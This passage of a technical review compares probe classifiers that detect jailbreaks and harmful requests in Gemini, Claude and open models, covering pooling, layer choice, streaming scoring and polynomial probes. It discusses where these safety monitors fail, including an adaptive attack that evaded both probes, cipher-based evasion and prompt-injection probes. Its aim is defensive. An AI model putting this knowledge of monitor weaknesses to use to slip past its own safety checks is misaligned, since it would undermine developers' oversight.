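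| Rolling attention with MultiMax pooling | 2.50% | 0.95% | 22.97% → 53.13% |
| AlphaEvolve, final | 2.53% | 0.96% | 27.61% → 60.09% |
| Rolling attention | 2.64% | 0.88% | 42.46% → 69.61% |
| Rolling attention, 20 heads | 2.74% | 0.87% | 50.58% → 69.84% |
| Attention, short training | 3.53% | 0.94% | 43.39% → 47.56% |

Flash drops from first place to last in this group. It returns only a verdict, so its error rates stay the same, while stricter thresholds can reduce the probes' false alarms, though they also reduce detections. The plain attention probe moves up to share third place with Gemini 2.5 Pro despite missing 92% of long attacks. All entries except Flash lie between 0.87% and 0.96%, which is too close to rank them.

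The stricter thresholds raise AlphaEvolve's miss rate on long attacks from 4.76% to 30.30%, and rolling attention's from 3.03% to 9.96%. The right weights depend on how a developer uses the flags. A developer whose flags trigger refusals has reason to prefer the second set, while one who sends flagged cases to a larger classifier can use a laxer threshold than either set produces.

### Choosing among 100 training runs

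Training starts from random weights, and the random seed affects how well a probe generalises. Kramár and colleagues train each design 100 times and compare three of the runs: the one with median validation error, the one with the lowest validation error, and the one with the lowest test error, which a developer couldn't identify in practice.

| Probe | Median run | Run chosen by validation | Best run on the test data |
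|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| AlphaEvolve | 2.9% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Rolling attention with MultiMax pooling | 3.1% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Attention | 3.8% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Mean linear | 6.4% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| MultiMax | 7.6% | 5.4% | 2.9% |
| EMA | 8.4% | 8.6% | 4.7% |

Choosing the run with the lowest validation error lowered the test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, but by only 0.3 for the median design. Much of the average gain came from the erratic MultiMax probes, and the EMA probe's test error rose slightly. Going from a median mean-pooled probe to a median rolling attention probe lowers the error by 3.7 points. The researchers conclude that architecture matters more than the choice of run, and calculate that its gain is over 13 times the median gain from choosing a run. Their calculation uses 2.5% as the best median error, but their detailed figures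 give 2.7%, which makes the ratio about 12 to 1.

That ratio compares the best design with one that was bound to fail on long prompts. Switching from attention to rolling attention saves 1.1 points, which is still more than three times the 0.3 points that selection gained for the attention probe.

The best attention run (last column) has a lower error than the chosen run of any redesigned probe, but developers couldn't identify it using validation data without long prompts. Rolling attention's advantage is partly its consistency. Its median run is within 0.5 points of its best, compared with 2.0 points for plain attention, so picking the right run matters less.

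### The same designs on Gemma 2

The Gemini probes and data are not public, so Kramár and colleagues also tested their designs on Gemma-2 9B, an open Google model. They used 12 public classification datasets on subjects such as ethics, truthfulness and news topics. They trained and tested each probe on the same kind of text, with no distribution shift.

| Probe | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Attention | 0.983 |
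| AlphaEvolve | 0.983 |
| MultiMax | 0.979 |
| Rolling attention | 0.979 |
| Logistic regression from earlier work | 0.951 |
| Mean linear, trained by the team | 0.815 |

These medians come from the nine datasets that the paper reports separately. The paper's text gives slightly different values, such as 0.975 for attention, but the order is similar. Plain attention performs best without distribution shift, though it leads rolling attention by only 0.004. A developer who uses windows to protect against long inputs apparently loses little performance on short ones.

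The bottom two rows are both linear probes, and the gap of 0.14 between them is much larger than any between the newer designs. On a dataset about virtue ethics, the team's version scored 0.67 against 0.99. The researchers had tuned their training settings for probes with at least 10 to 100 times as many weights.

In the cyber-attack tests, for instance, better settings might have lowered the mean probe's 70.48% miss rate on existing jailbreaks. So although the redesigned probes beat the linear ones in every comparison, their architecture probably contributed less than those results suggest.

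### Updating the score one token at a time

Attention pooling is practical even for a million tokens because the probe uses the same learned query $q$ throughout. The score $q \cdot y_j$ of an earlier token never changes, so the probe needs to process each token only once. In a language model's own attention layers, every new token has a new query that the model compares with all the earlier tokens, so the total work grows with the square of the length.

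For each head, it stores the current average $A_n$ and the sum of the unnormalised weights, $Z_n = \sum_{j \le n} e^{q \cdot y_j}$. When token $n+1$ arrives, the update is

$$Z_{n+1} = Z_n + e^{q \cdot y_{n+1}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{e^{q \cdot y_{n+1}}}{Z_{n+1}}, \qquad A_{n+1} = A_n + \beta\,(v \cdot y_{n+1} - A_n)$$

The new token pulls the average towards its own value by a fraction $\beta$, its share of the total weight. Applied to the invented request "Write ransomware for me please", with the token and attention scores used before, the update gives:

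| New token | Token score | $Z$ | $\beta$ | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write | −1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| ransomware | 4 | 21.1 | 0.95 | 3.76 |
| for | −1 | 22.1 | 0.05 | 3.55 |
| me | −1 | 23.1 | 0.04 | 3.35 |
| please | −2 | 24.1 | 0.04 | 3.13 |

The result is 3.1, the same as averaging the whole request at once. Each step takes the same time and memory no matter how long the text already is. Since $Z$ could grow too large for a computer to represent, an implementation stores $\log Z$ instead.

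Each head of a rolling attention probe needs to store only the values and weights of the latest ten tokens and the highest window average so far. The probe also stays responsive to new tokens in long texts. If all tokens have equal attention scores, the 900,000th token makes up 1/900,000 of a plain attention probe's average, but a tenth of the newest window's average. These properties would be useful for a monitor that has to stop an answer partway through, but Kramár and colleagues tested their probes only on complete prompts.

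## Claude's output probe: scoring during generation and reading every layer

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes a linear probe that keeps scoring while Claude writes its answer, so a system can stop the answer partway through. The Gemini probes classify a complete prompt instead. The Claude probe also reads every layer of the model rather than one.

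Some attacks are easier to recognise in the answer than in the prompt. In one example from the paper, the prompt contains code with several functions, each returning a fragment of a question, and the attacker asks Claude to assemble the fragments and answer. No passage of the prompt states the whole question, but the answer has to address it. The activations of the answer's tokens also carry information from the prompt, so the probe scores the answer in context.

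### One label for a whole exchange

Each training label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to score each token as it is generated. The obvious approach is to give every token the label of its exchange and train with the usual cross-entropy loss.

Cunningham and colleagues explain what goes wrong with two exchanges that share a harmless opening. Exchange A then turns harmful and has the label 1. Exchange B stays harmless and has the label 0. A language model computes each activation from the text up to that token only, so the activations in the opening are identical in both exchanges. The probe must therefore give each opening token the same probability $p$ in A and in B, and its combined loss on that token is

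$$-\ln p - \ln(1-p)$$

This loss is lowest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals 1.39. At a more sensible probability for harmless text, such as 0.02, the loss is 3.93, so training pushes the opening's probability towards 0.5.

More generally, if a share $r$ of the training exchanges that start with a given opening later become harmful, the loss is lowest at $p = r$. That value is a good forecast of how the exchange will end, but a monitor that can cut off an answer has to detect whether anything harmful has appeared yet, because a chemistry student may well open with the same question as an attacker.

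### Smoothing the scores and weighting the loss

The researchers changed the training in two ways. First, they average the raw scores of the latest 16 tokens before computing the loss:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} s_{t-k}, \qquad s_t = v \cdot x_t + b$$

A single token that scores +4 among others at −1 raises this 16-token average only to −0.69. It takes 16 such tokens in a row to reach +4. The loss skips the first 15 positions because they don't have a full window, and an exchange shorter than 16 tokens gets one average over all its tokens.

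This also removes a mismatch in Anthropic's 2025 EMA probe, which learned its weights from whole-prompt averages and then applied them to single tokens. The new probe both trains on and scores short stretches of text.

Second, the loss gives more weight to positions with high scores:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} w_t \,\ell_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau_w}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau_w}}$$

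Here $\ell_t$ is the cross-entropy loss at position $t$, computed with the exchange's label, and $\tau_w$ is a temperature that the researchers set to 1. A very high temperature would weight all positions equally, while one near zero would leave only the highest-scoring position.

In an invented exchange, the probe scores the first 100 positions at −4 and the next 20 at +3, though real smoothed scores would climb gradually between the two. If the exchange is harmful, these are very good scores, because they stay low through the opening and rise when the harm begins. If it is harmless, the last 20 positions are a serious false alarm.

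| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.36 | 0.07 |
| Harmless | 0.52 | 3.03 |

Equal weights penalise the correct behaviour more than the false alarm. With softmax weights, the 100 opening positions in the harmful exchange get only 0.5% of the weight in total, so the harmful label hardly raises their scores. In exchange B, where no position scores high, the opening gets a substantial share of the weight, and the harmless label lowers its scores. Training therefore lowers the opening's scores more than it raises them, whereas with equal weights the two effects are the same size.

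Weighting by the size of the probe's score, regardless of sign, would fail here. The opening would get 93% of the weight, and training would penalize the probe for correctly scoring it as harmless.

The method resembles the softmax pooling that McKenzie and colleagues tested, but it weights the loss at each position instead of weighting token scores to get one score per text. Its protection also weakens as the harmless opening gets longer. If the number of opening positions scoring −4 rose from 100 to 10,000, the opening would have 31% of the weight, and the harmful label would pull its scores up again. Those positions would have to score about −8.6 to bring the opening's weight back to 0.5%. The same arithmetic dilutes an attention probe on long prompts, but here it affects only training.

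Cunningham and colleagues also tried two losses from Anthropic's earlier work on classifiers. One uses the highest probability so far (the running maximum) as the prediction at each position, because a single flag ends the answer. Training then corrects only the highest-scoring position, so it can get stuck. The other loss starts with the ordinary probability and gradually shifts to the running maximum. Probes trained with either loss let more attacks through than those trained with the smoothed softmax loss.

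### A moving average in use

In use, the probe replaces the 16-token window with an exponential moving average of the raw scores. This requires storing one number per conversation instead of the latest 16 scores. That saves little memory, so the benefit is mostly simpler code. The researchers never tried training with the moving average because the window worked well.

The paper doesn't give the weight of the newest token in this average. With a weight of about 0.12, the average age of the scores would match that of a 16-token window. If token scores jump from −4 to +3, the window average rises above zero after ten harmful tokens and the moving average after seven. If the threshold is near zero and the probe recognises the content immediately, the user would see at most a few words of harmful content under either rule.

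### The static test

The researchers trained the probe on Claude Sonnet 4, using about a quarter of the available synthetic exchanges. More data didn't improve it. A larger classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, supplied probabilities as labels, but the plain yes-or-no labels from the data pipeline worked about as well.

The researchers tested the classifiers on roughly 7,000 exchanges in which human red-teamers had tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these red-teamers had contributed to the classifiers' training data, so the test involves a shift from synthetic to human attacks. A language model graded the answers against a rubric to decide which were harmful, and further filters removed refusals. The researchers set each classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

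The attack success rate against the best probe was about 1.4%. The probe did better than a separate classifier about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5 and almost as well as one fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 itself. In the ablation, training with neither smoothing nor softmax weighting gave the worst result. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best. Window sizes around 16 were best, and much shorter or much longer windows did worse.

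This is a strong result for a classifier that needs almost no compute to run, but several features of the test make it look better than it is. An attack counts as blocked if the probe flags the exchange at any point, even if most of the harmful answer has already appeared. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate the attacks' success rate. They also compared losses, window sizes and numbers of layers on these same exchanges, so the 1.4% is the result for the best of several designs and would probably be a little higher on new attacks. Finally, the attacks were a fixed collection, and nobody in this test was searching for prompts that the probe misses.

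The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. The threshold doesn't prevent this, because few of WildChat's general conversations resemble a question from a working chemist. A probe can flag 0.1% of ordinary traffic but a much larger share of the requests from a university laboratory. In Anthropic's deployed system, a flag from the probe only sends the exchange to a larger classifier, so such errors do less harm.

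The other gap is that the researchers cut the test exchanges at 20,000 tokens, about 2% of the length of Gemini's long prompts, so we can learn little from the test about prompts of a million tokens. The Claude probe has an obvious advantage over a mean probe on such prompts, since later harmless text can't undo a flag. But, like the EMA probe on Gemini, it can raise a false alarm at every token. The softmax-weighted loss should help by pushing down the highest scores in harmless training exchanges, though only at the lengths it trains on. Kramár and colleagues do have million-token prompts, but they did not test flagging partway through an answer or probes that read every layer, so neither study covers a streaming probe on very long inputs.

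### Joining all the layers

For a linear probe, joining the activations of several layers amounts to adding up one score per layer:

$$s_t = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} v_\ell \cdot x_t^{(\ell)} + b$$

Training adjusts all the $v_\ell$ together, so a layer can contribute a small correction even if a probe on that layer alone would perform poorly. The probe that used every layer had an attack success rate of about 1.4%, and probes that used fewer layers consistently let more attacks through.

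This seems to conflict with the remark by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues in 2025 that linear probes stayed strong "right up until the final layer". If a probe works well on nearly any layer, it isn't obvious why the 2026 probe should need all of them.

Both can be true, because equally good layers may make partly different mistakes. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of 80 layers separates harmful from harmless exchanges by 5 standard deviations, and that the random errors of any two layers have a correlation of 0.8. Adding up the layers cancels some of the error and raises the separation to about 5.6 standard deviations.

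| | One layer | 80 layers |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.9998 | 0.99996 |
| Attacks missed at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 2.8% | 0.6% |

At the strict threshold that a deployed monitor needs, the combined probe misses less than a quarter as many attacks, a difference that does not show up in AUROC. The 2025 remark comes without figures, so a gap of this size could easily have gone unreported. The two studies also differ in the Claude model, the kind of harm, and whether the probe reads answers, and any of these could matter.

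Different jailbreaks may also disturb different layers. A cipher might obscure a request in the early layers, which deal mostly with the surface of the text, while the later layers still represent its meaning. The published comparison can't confirm this because it reports only an overall success rate for each number of layers, without breaking it down by attack.

### What many layers cost

An all-layer probe still takes little compute to run. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for the smaller Gemma 3 4B run as a separate classifier. They assume that the 27B model has 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. McKenzie and colleagues list 62 layers and 5,376 numbers, which would raise the estimate to about 667,000 operations. Gemma 3 4B would still need roughly 12,000 times as many.

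Training is harder because of the amount of data. At two bytes per number, one layer of Llama-3.3-70B produces about 16 megabytes of activations for a 1,000-token conversation, and all 80 layers produce 1.3 gigabytes. Anthropic's 2025 training set had 70,000 prompts. Activations for that many 1,000-token conversations would take up 1.1 terabytes for one layer and 92 terabytes for all 80.

Anthropic and Google give opposite advice on whether to save activations for training. Anthropic's team recomputes them and discards them after use, because moving them out of the chips' fast memory took far longer than computing them again. The team trains many versions of a probe at once on each fresh batch, so one computation serves them all. Google's team saves the activations to disk, and attributes the difference to its use of a single layer. A small machine can then train the probes without hosting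 Gemini.

Recomputing activations instead of storing them also limits what a developer can try. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe for 1,000 passes over the data. With recomputed activations, they would have had to run Gemini over the whole training set 1,000 times or find a training method that needs far fewer passes. Their search through 2,500 designs would also have taken much more compute. A developer who reads every layer therefore has less freedom to experiment with pooling. No published study tests whether the rolling attention probe would gain as much from extra layers as Claude's linear probe did.

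### Choosing a single layer

Developers who use one layer mostly choose it near the middle, for different reasons.

| Probe | Layer | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes probes on Llama-3.3-70B | 31 of 80 | cross-validation on synthetic training texts |
| Cyber-attack probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash | halfway up | no comparison reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4 probe | all | attack success on human red-team exchanges |

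McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 by cross-validating an early version of their probe. They split the training data into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on each part. In a later run, layer 30 did slightly better. Accuracy rose up to that layer and then declined slowly, so the exact choice probably made little difference on familiar data.

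However, the validation texts came from the same synthetic set as the training texts. The procedure finds the layer that best separates GPT-4o's high-stakes messages from its low-stakes ones, which may not be the best one for medical reports or human red-teaming prompts. McKenzie and colleagues tested the chosen layer on such texts but did not compare layers again on them.

Probes often score so high on familiar data that the scores barely distinguish one layer from another. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, trained probes to detect instructions that an attacker has planted in the emails, files and web pages an AI agent reads. On held-out training data from six open models, AUROC was close to 1.0 at most layers, so they used the layer closest to the middle among those within 0.005 of the best.

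That rule is a sensible tie-breaker, but their other results show that a near-perfect score guarantees little. In the same kind of evaluation, a classifier that saw only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. A probe at any layer could score well by picking up those cues.

Kale and Vishwanath then kept the layer and classifier type fixed and added three kinds of examples to the training data: the same moments from conversations without an attack, harmless text in the attackers' formatting, and attacks without that formatting. In applications the probe had trained on, false alarms fell from 57% to 17% on attack-free versions of the same moments and from 96% to 11% on harmless text in the attackers' formatting. If a probe can learn a shortcut from its training data, comparing layers on more of the same data will not reveal it.

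### Whether the best layer stays best

For jailbreaks, *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious prompts were more than 98% accurate on familiar data but lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data. When accuracy can fall that far, a half-point lead for one layer on familiar data is almost useless for predicting which layer will do best on unfamiliar data.

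A more direct test comes from models that accept both images and text. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) compared jailbreak detectors at different layers and found that the middle layers worked best. The researchers chose a layer by how well it separated a small, carefully paired set of harmless and harmful prompts. To see whether the choice depended on that set, they repeated the selection with others, including an unpaired mix of 100 ordinary instructions and 100 harmful requests.

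The best-scoring layer moved from 16 to 17 with one set and to 20 with the rough mix. When tested on the attacks, layer 17 did marginally better than layer 16, the original choice from the selection data. Choosing any layer next to 16 would have made detection only slightly worse. The detectors use a different method from Anthropic's and Google's probes, so the result may not apply to those probes.

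The last layer looks like a riskier choice than the middle, because it mainly serves to predict the next token and may discard or rearrange information that doesn't help with that. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) uses the last layer in one version of its jailbreak detector, arguing that it inherits the information the model has gathered in all the earlier ones. The other version uses whichever layer in the second half of the model best separates 250 calibration prompts.

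*What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) found such a loss with a detector based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The useful signal was concentrated in layers about 50% to 85% of the way up the model. From a layer at 69% depth to the final one, the score of one of the detector's features fell from 0.798 to 0.718 on Llama, from 0.752 to 0.743 on Qwen3, and from 0.796 to 0.458 on Gemma. The size of the loss evidently depends on the model, and a developer who tested only Qwen3 would see no reason to avoid the last layer.

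*TERM* (2026), which measures the entropy of attention in ten models, also reports broad ranges of useful layers, a sharp drop at the final layer of the smallest Qwen3 model, and local dips in the Gemma models. Harmful requests were much easier to separate from school maths problems than from harmless instructions, so a validation set of easy harmless texts will make a wide range of layers look equally good. A trained probe, unlike these entropy features, may be able to recover information from a layer where entropy shows nothing. The phrase "right up until" in Anthropic's 2025 remark leaves it unclear whether the final layer itself did worse.

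Early layers have a different weakness. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compares a probe on an early layer of a model with one on a middle layer.

| Measure | Early-layer probe | Middle-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, harmful against harmless prompts | 0.643 | 0.933 |
| Plain harmful prompts blocked | 21% | 89% |
| Adaptively attacked prompts blocked | 0% | 0% |

The early-layer probe separated two collections of harmless prompts (AUROC 0.866) better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, so it had largely learned to detect topics. The Claude probe reads every layer, and the early ones might contribute to its false alarms on scientific requests. Cunningham and colleagues could check this by comparing the false-alarm rate on those requests for different sets of layers, but they don't report that comparison.

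The bottom row is more worrying. The middle layer was by far the better choice on ordinary harmful prompts, but it had no advantage against the adaptive attack, which got all 300 of its prompts past both probes. The attack lowered the middle-layer probe's scores by 66 points on average, compared with 25 for the early-layer probe, and even the highest-scoring attacked prompt was well below the middle-layer probe's threshold.

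This evidence favours middle layers over the earliest and latest ones, but it gives no reason to trust an exact layer chosen on familiar data. A developer who can use only one layer could leave a whole family of jailbreaks out of training and compare a few middle layers on it. With Anthropic's method of recomputing activations, those probes could all train in the same run. Joining the layers avoids having to choose one, and Anthropic's static test is the best evidence that this helps against human attacks. But training still sets each layer's weight using familiar data, so those weights can also be wrong for a new jailbreak.

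## Polynomial probes on open models: what non-linear scoring adds

The Claude probe reads every layer, but it scores each token with a weighted sum. Most of the Gemini probes pass each activation through an MLP first. The Gemini results can't show what the MLP contributes, because the probes with an MLP also pool differently from the linear probes they beat. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2026) keeps the pooling fixed and varies only the scoring. Its truncated polynomial classifier (TPC) starts as an ordinary linear probe and adds terms that multiply parts of the activation together.

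### What a weighted sum can't separate

A linear probe can detect two features that are harmful only together by adding a score for each, much as the two MultiMax heads did with "Write" and "ransomware". But it fails when one feature reverses the meaning of another.

In an invented example, feature $a$ is +1 for prompts in a cipher and −1 for prompts in plain text. Feature $b$ is high for harmful requests in plain text but low for harmful requests in cipher, because the cipher disturbs the activations.

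| Prompt | $a$ | $b$ | Harmful? | $-ab$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −1 | +1 | yes | +1 |
| Plain | −1 | −1 | no | −1 |
| Cipher | +1 | −1 | yes | +1 |
| Cipher | +1 | +1 | no | −1 |

A linear probe computes $v_1 a + v_2 b + c$. Its scores for the two harmful prompts sum to $2c$, and so do its scores for the two harmless ones. It therefore can't score both harmful prompts above both harmless ones, whatever its weights. The product $-ab$ separates the two groups.

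In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) ran this kind of test on synthetic data, hiding two such features in vectors of 64 numbers. A linear probe got 50.1% right, which is chance level, and a probe with all pairwise products got 100%.

Another, more realistic test was to detect cases where a model either complies with a risky prompt or refuses a harmless one. A linear classifier using two scores, one for the prompt's risk and one for refusal, reached an AUROC of 0.906, while a second-degree classifier using the same scores reached 0.976. The linear classifier did far better than chance, probably because one of the four combinations of risk and refusal was rare in the data. Real data may often be like this, in which case adding products of the scores would help less.

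### The polynomial

Oldfield and colleagues first average the activations of all tokens in a prompt into one vector $\bar x$, so this is mean pooling before scoring. A probe with every pairwise product would then compute

$$s = b + v \cdot \bar x + \sum_{i}\sum_{j} W_{ij}\,\bar x_i\,\bar x_j$$

Here $b$ is again the learned constant. On Gemma 3 27B, with 5,376 numbers per activation, $W$ alone would have 29 million weights. Products of three numbers at a time would need 155 billion. The TPC instead raises a limited number of weighted sums to a power:

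$$s_N = b + v \cdot \bar x + \sum_{k=2}^{N}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \lambda_{k,r}\,(u_{k,r} \cdot \bar x)^k$$

Each $u_{k,r}$ is a learned vector as long as the activation, and each $\lambda_{k,r}$ is a single learned number. Powers are enough to produce products, since

$$ab = \tfrac{1}{4}(a+b)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(a-b)^2$$

The polynomial probe uses $N = 5$ and $R = 64$. On Gemma, each term after the linear one has about 344,000 weights, and the whole probe has 1.38 million. An MLP probe of the same size has 257 hidden units.

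Averaging features before multiplying them weakens the pairwise signal on long prompts. Suppose two features both equal 1 throughout a harmful request and 0 elsewhere, and the request makes up 1% of the prompt. Each feature then averages 0.01, and their product is 0.0001. The pairwise signal shrinks with the square of the request's share of the prompt, so a TPC does not fix the dilution that made the mean probe fail on Gemini. Like the sum of MultiMax's heads, the product can also combine features from unrelated parts of a text.

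One argument for polynomials over MLPs is theoretical. Two networks can give identical outputs while storing the same information in different coordinates, so Lee and Kondor want a family of probes that can produce the same scores after any rotation, stretching or shift of the activations. They prove that if the family must also be a linear space of finite dimension, it has to consist of all polynomials up to some degree. MLPs with a fixed number of hidden units, each with its own bias term, also meet the first requirement. The theorem excludes them only because the sum of two such MLPs can need more hidden units, so they don't form a linear space. It doesn't establish which kind of probe detects new jailbreaks better.

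Oldfield and colleagues also value being able to calculate exactly how much each pair of numbers in the activation adds to the score. Their second-degree probe gave a request for nuclear bomb instructions a score of 18.11, and the top pairs they list contributed 0.005 each. They acknowledge that these contributions are spread over many combinations and hard to interpret.

### Training one term at a time

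An ordinary training run would adjust all five terms together, and nothing would ensure that the first two or three worked without the rest. Oldfield and colleagues train the terms in order:

1. Fit the linear probe, $b + v \cdot \bar x$, by logistic regression and freeze it.
2. Add the second-degree term and train only its weights, to reduce the cross-entropy loss of the combined score.
3. Freeze those weights too, and repeat with the third, fourth and fifth degrees.

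Each stage corrects the errors left by the one before. A developer can stop the calculation after any term and still have a trained classifier. Stopping after the first term gives the original linear probe. When the researchers trained all terms together instead, the shortened versions did much worse.

The simplest way to use the probe is to evaluate the same number of terms for every input, chosen to fit the available compute. The number of terms can also vary by input. In that case, the probe converts its running score $s$ into a probability $p = \sigma(s)$ after each term and stops if $p \le \delta$ or $p \ge 1 - \delta$. At $\delta = 0.5$ it always stops after the linear term, and smaller values of $\delta$ make it continue more often.

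In the researchers' example, the prompt "How do I make a bomb?" scores −0.12 after the linear term, 0.62 after the second and 1.39 after the third, which correspond to probabilities of 0.47, 0.65 and 0.80. With $\delta = 0.5$, the probe would stop after the linear term and wrongly classify the prompt as harmless. It would correctly classify it as harmful with $\delta = 0.4$, stopping after the second term, and with $\delta = 0.2$, stopping after the third.

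On Gemma, stopping early often matched the full polynomial while using only slightly more weights per prompt than the linear probe. The saving is small in absolute terms, because the full polynomial needs about 1.4 million multiplications per prompt, while Gemma needs roughly 27 billion per token. A developer already running Gemma could evaluate all five terms every time with little added computation. Early stopping matters far more when the last stage is a separate language model, an extension that Oldfield and colleagues suggest but don't test.

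Stopping early also has a weakness on unfamiliar misuse, because the later terms can correct the linear probe only when its score is uncertain. If a new jailbreak lowers the linear probability to 0.01, the probe stops there for any $\delta$ of 0.01 or more, even if the second term would have caught the attack. The range of uncertain scores is also centred on 0.5, which suits a threshold of 0.5 but not a deployed monitor with a very low false-positive rate. If such a monitor flags only prompts above 0.99, then at $\delta = 0.1$ it stops early on a prompt scoring 0.95 and doesn't flag it, though another term might have raised the score past the threshold. A developer would have to centre the range on the threshold in use.

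### Results on familiar kinds of prompt

The main experiments use WildGuardMix, a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written to get around a model's safety training. Oldfield and colleagues trained on about 69,000 prompts, held back another 17,352 from the same file for validation, and tested on a separate set of 1,725. They ran each design five times on four open models and chose between two layers by validation score. The table gives the mean F1 on the test set.

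| Monitored model | Linear | Second-degree only | MLP | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The TPC beat the MLP of the same size on all four models, but by only 0.1 to 0.7 points. Accuracy near 89% on 1,725 prompts has a margin of error of about ±1.5 points, and averaging five training runs doesn't reduce this sampling error. Comparing probes on the same prompts helps, but a 0.4-point lead is still only about seven prompts. It is therefore safer to conclude that the TPC is as good as the MLP than that it is better. The second-degree probe did best on Llama, with about a quarter as many weights, so the higher powers may contribute little.

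The gains over the linear probe are 0.8, 0.04, 1.4 and 1.2 points. Choosing a better layer can improve the score as much. On Gemma, moving the linear probe from layer 40 to layer 32 raised its score from 86.86 to 88.03, a larger gain than the polynomial terms added at layer 32.

Oldfield and colleagues compared linear probes and TPCs at different layers of Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the TPC's extra terms helped less on test prompts than on validation prompts. Over ten combinations of model and layer, the TPC's average lead was 1.7 points on validation and 0.5 on test. At layer 8 of the 3B model, it led by 2.0 points on validation but trailed by 0.05 on test. More than two-thirds of the average lead on these two models was therefore specific to prompts from the training file. The pattern reversed on Gemma and gpt-oss, where the TPC gained more on test than on validation.

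### Other datasets, but no unfamiliar jailbreak

Oldfield and colleagues also tested the probes trained on WildGuardMix on three other datasets, without retraining. They did this for one model, Gemma, at layer 40, with the threshold left at 0.5. The MLP in this comparison has several layers and, like the TPC, can stop early.

| Test set | Error | Linear | Early-exit MLP | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
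| ToxicChat | harmful prompts missed | 21.3% | 17.2% | 17.8% |
| ToxicChat | harmless prompts flagged | 12.5% | 10.1% | 8.0% |
| OpenAI moderation set | harmful texts missed | 14.6% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| OpenAI moderation set | harmless texts flagged | 32.6% | 34.5% | 32.0% |
| HarmBench, plain requests | harmful prompts missed | 2 of 200 | 1 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

This is better evidence for non-linear scoring than the main results. On ToxicChat and the moderation set, the TPC made fewer errors of both kinds than the linear probe, so a shift in the scores relative to the threshold can't fully explain the improvement. The clearest difference is the drop in false alarms on ToxicChat, which has more than 4,700 harmless prompts.

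The false-positive rates are still far too high for a monitor that blocks requests. The researchers blame much of this on different ideas of what counts as harmful. For example, the probes flagged a prompt asking for a love story in which the girl dies, though ToxicChat labels it harmless.

None of these tests holds out a family of jailbreaks. WildGuardMix has adversarial prompts in both its training and test sets, and the HarmBench requests are plain. A held-out test would be easy to add because the code is public and the probes are small. One could train a linear probe, an MLP and a TPC on the same averaged activations with one family left out, then compare their miss rates on that family at a fixed false-positive rate.

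There is reason to expect mixed results, because a more flexible probe can represent the right rule but needs examples to learn when to apply it. Suppose the training data in the cipher example contains only plain text. Then $a$ is always −1, so $b$ and $-ab$ are equal on every training prompt, and the data gives no basis for choosing between them. They differ when a prompt is in cipher. A more flexible probe also has more ways to fit the training data, and some of these may perform worse than a weighted sum on a new attack.

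In a grammar task by Lee and Kondor, such flexibility hurt performance even on familiar data. A classifier with every pairwise product of 60 scores fitted the training data almost perfectly, but its test AUROC was 0.82 to 0.87, compared with 0.90 to 0.96 for a version restricted to a single product. Both did better than the linear version, which scored 0.73 to 0.76. Oldfield and colleagues haven't tested TPCs on small training sets, which are usual for rare kinds of misuse, and expect that TPCs would need stronger regularisation there.

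### Linear and MLP probes on held-out attacks

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, come closer to the missing test. They leave out one dataset at a time, train a probe on the others, and measure how well it ranks the omitted dataset's malicious prompts above a shared pool of harmless ones. Nine datasets contain malicious prompts, including jailbreaks, plain harmful requests and prompt injections. They probe two layers in each of three models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B.

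Their study is mainly about suffixes, like the question Anthropic appended to prompts in its bioweapon study. Because they repeat the tests with several probe designs, it also allows a comparison between an MLP probe and a mean-pooled one. These are the average AUROCs over the six combinations of model and layer:

| | No suffix | Suffix asking for "malicious" or "benign" |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.934 | 0.946 |
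| MLP | 0.944 | 0.956 |

Without a suffix, the MLP probe scored higher in all six combinations, by 0.002 (Qwen at layer 27) to 0.022 (Gemma at layer 47). Its average lead of about 0.01 is slightly smaller than the gain from the suffix, and using both gives almost exactly the sum of the two gains. The MLP probe therefore keeps its advantage on datasets left out of training, at least as a small improvement in ranking.

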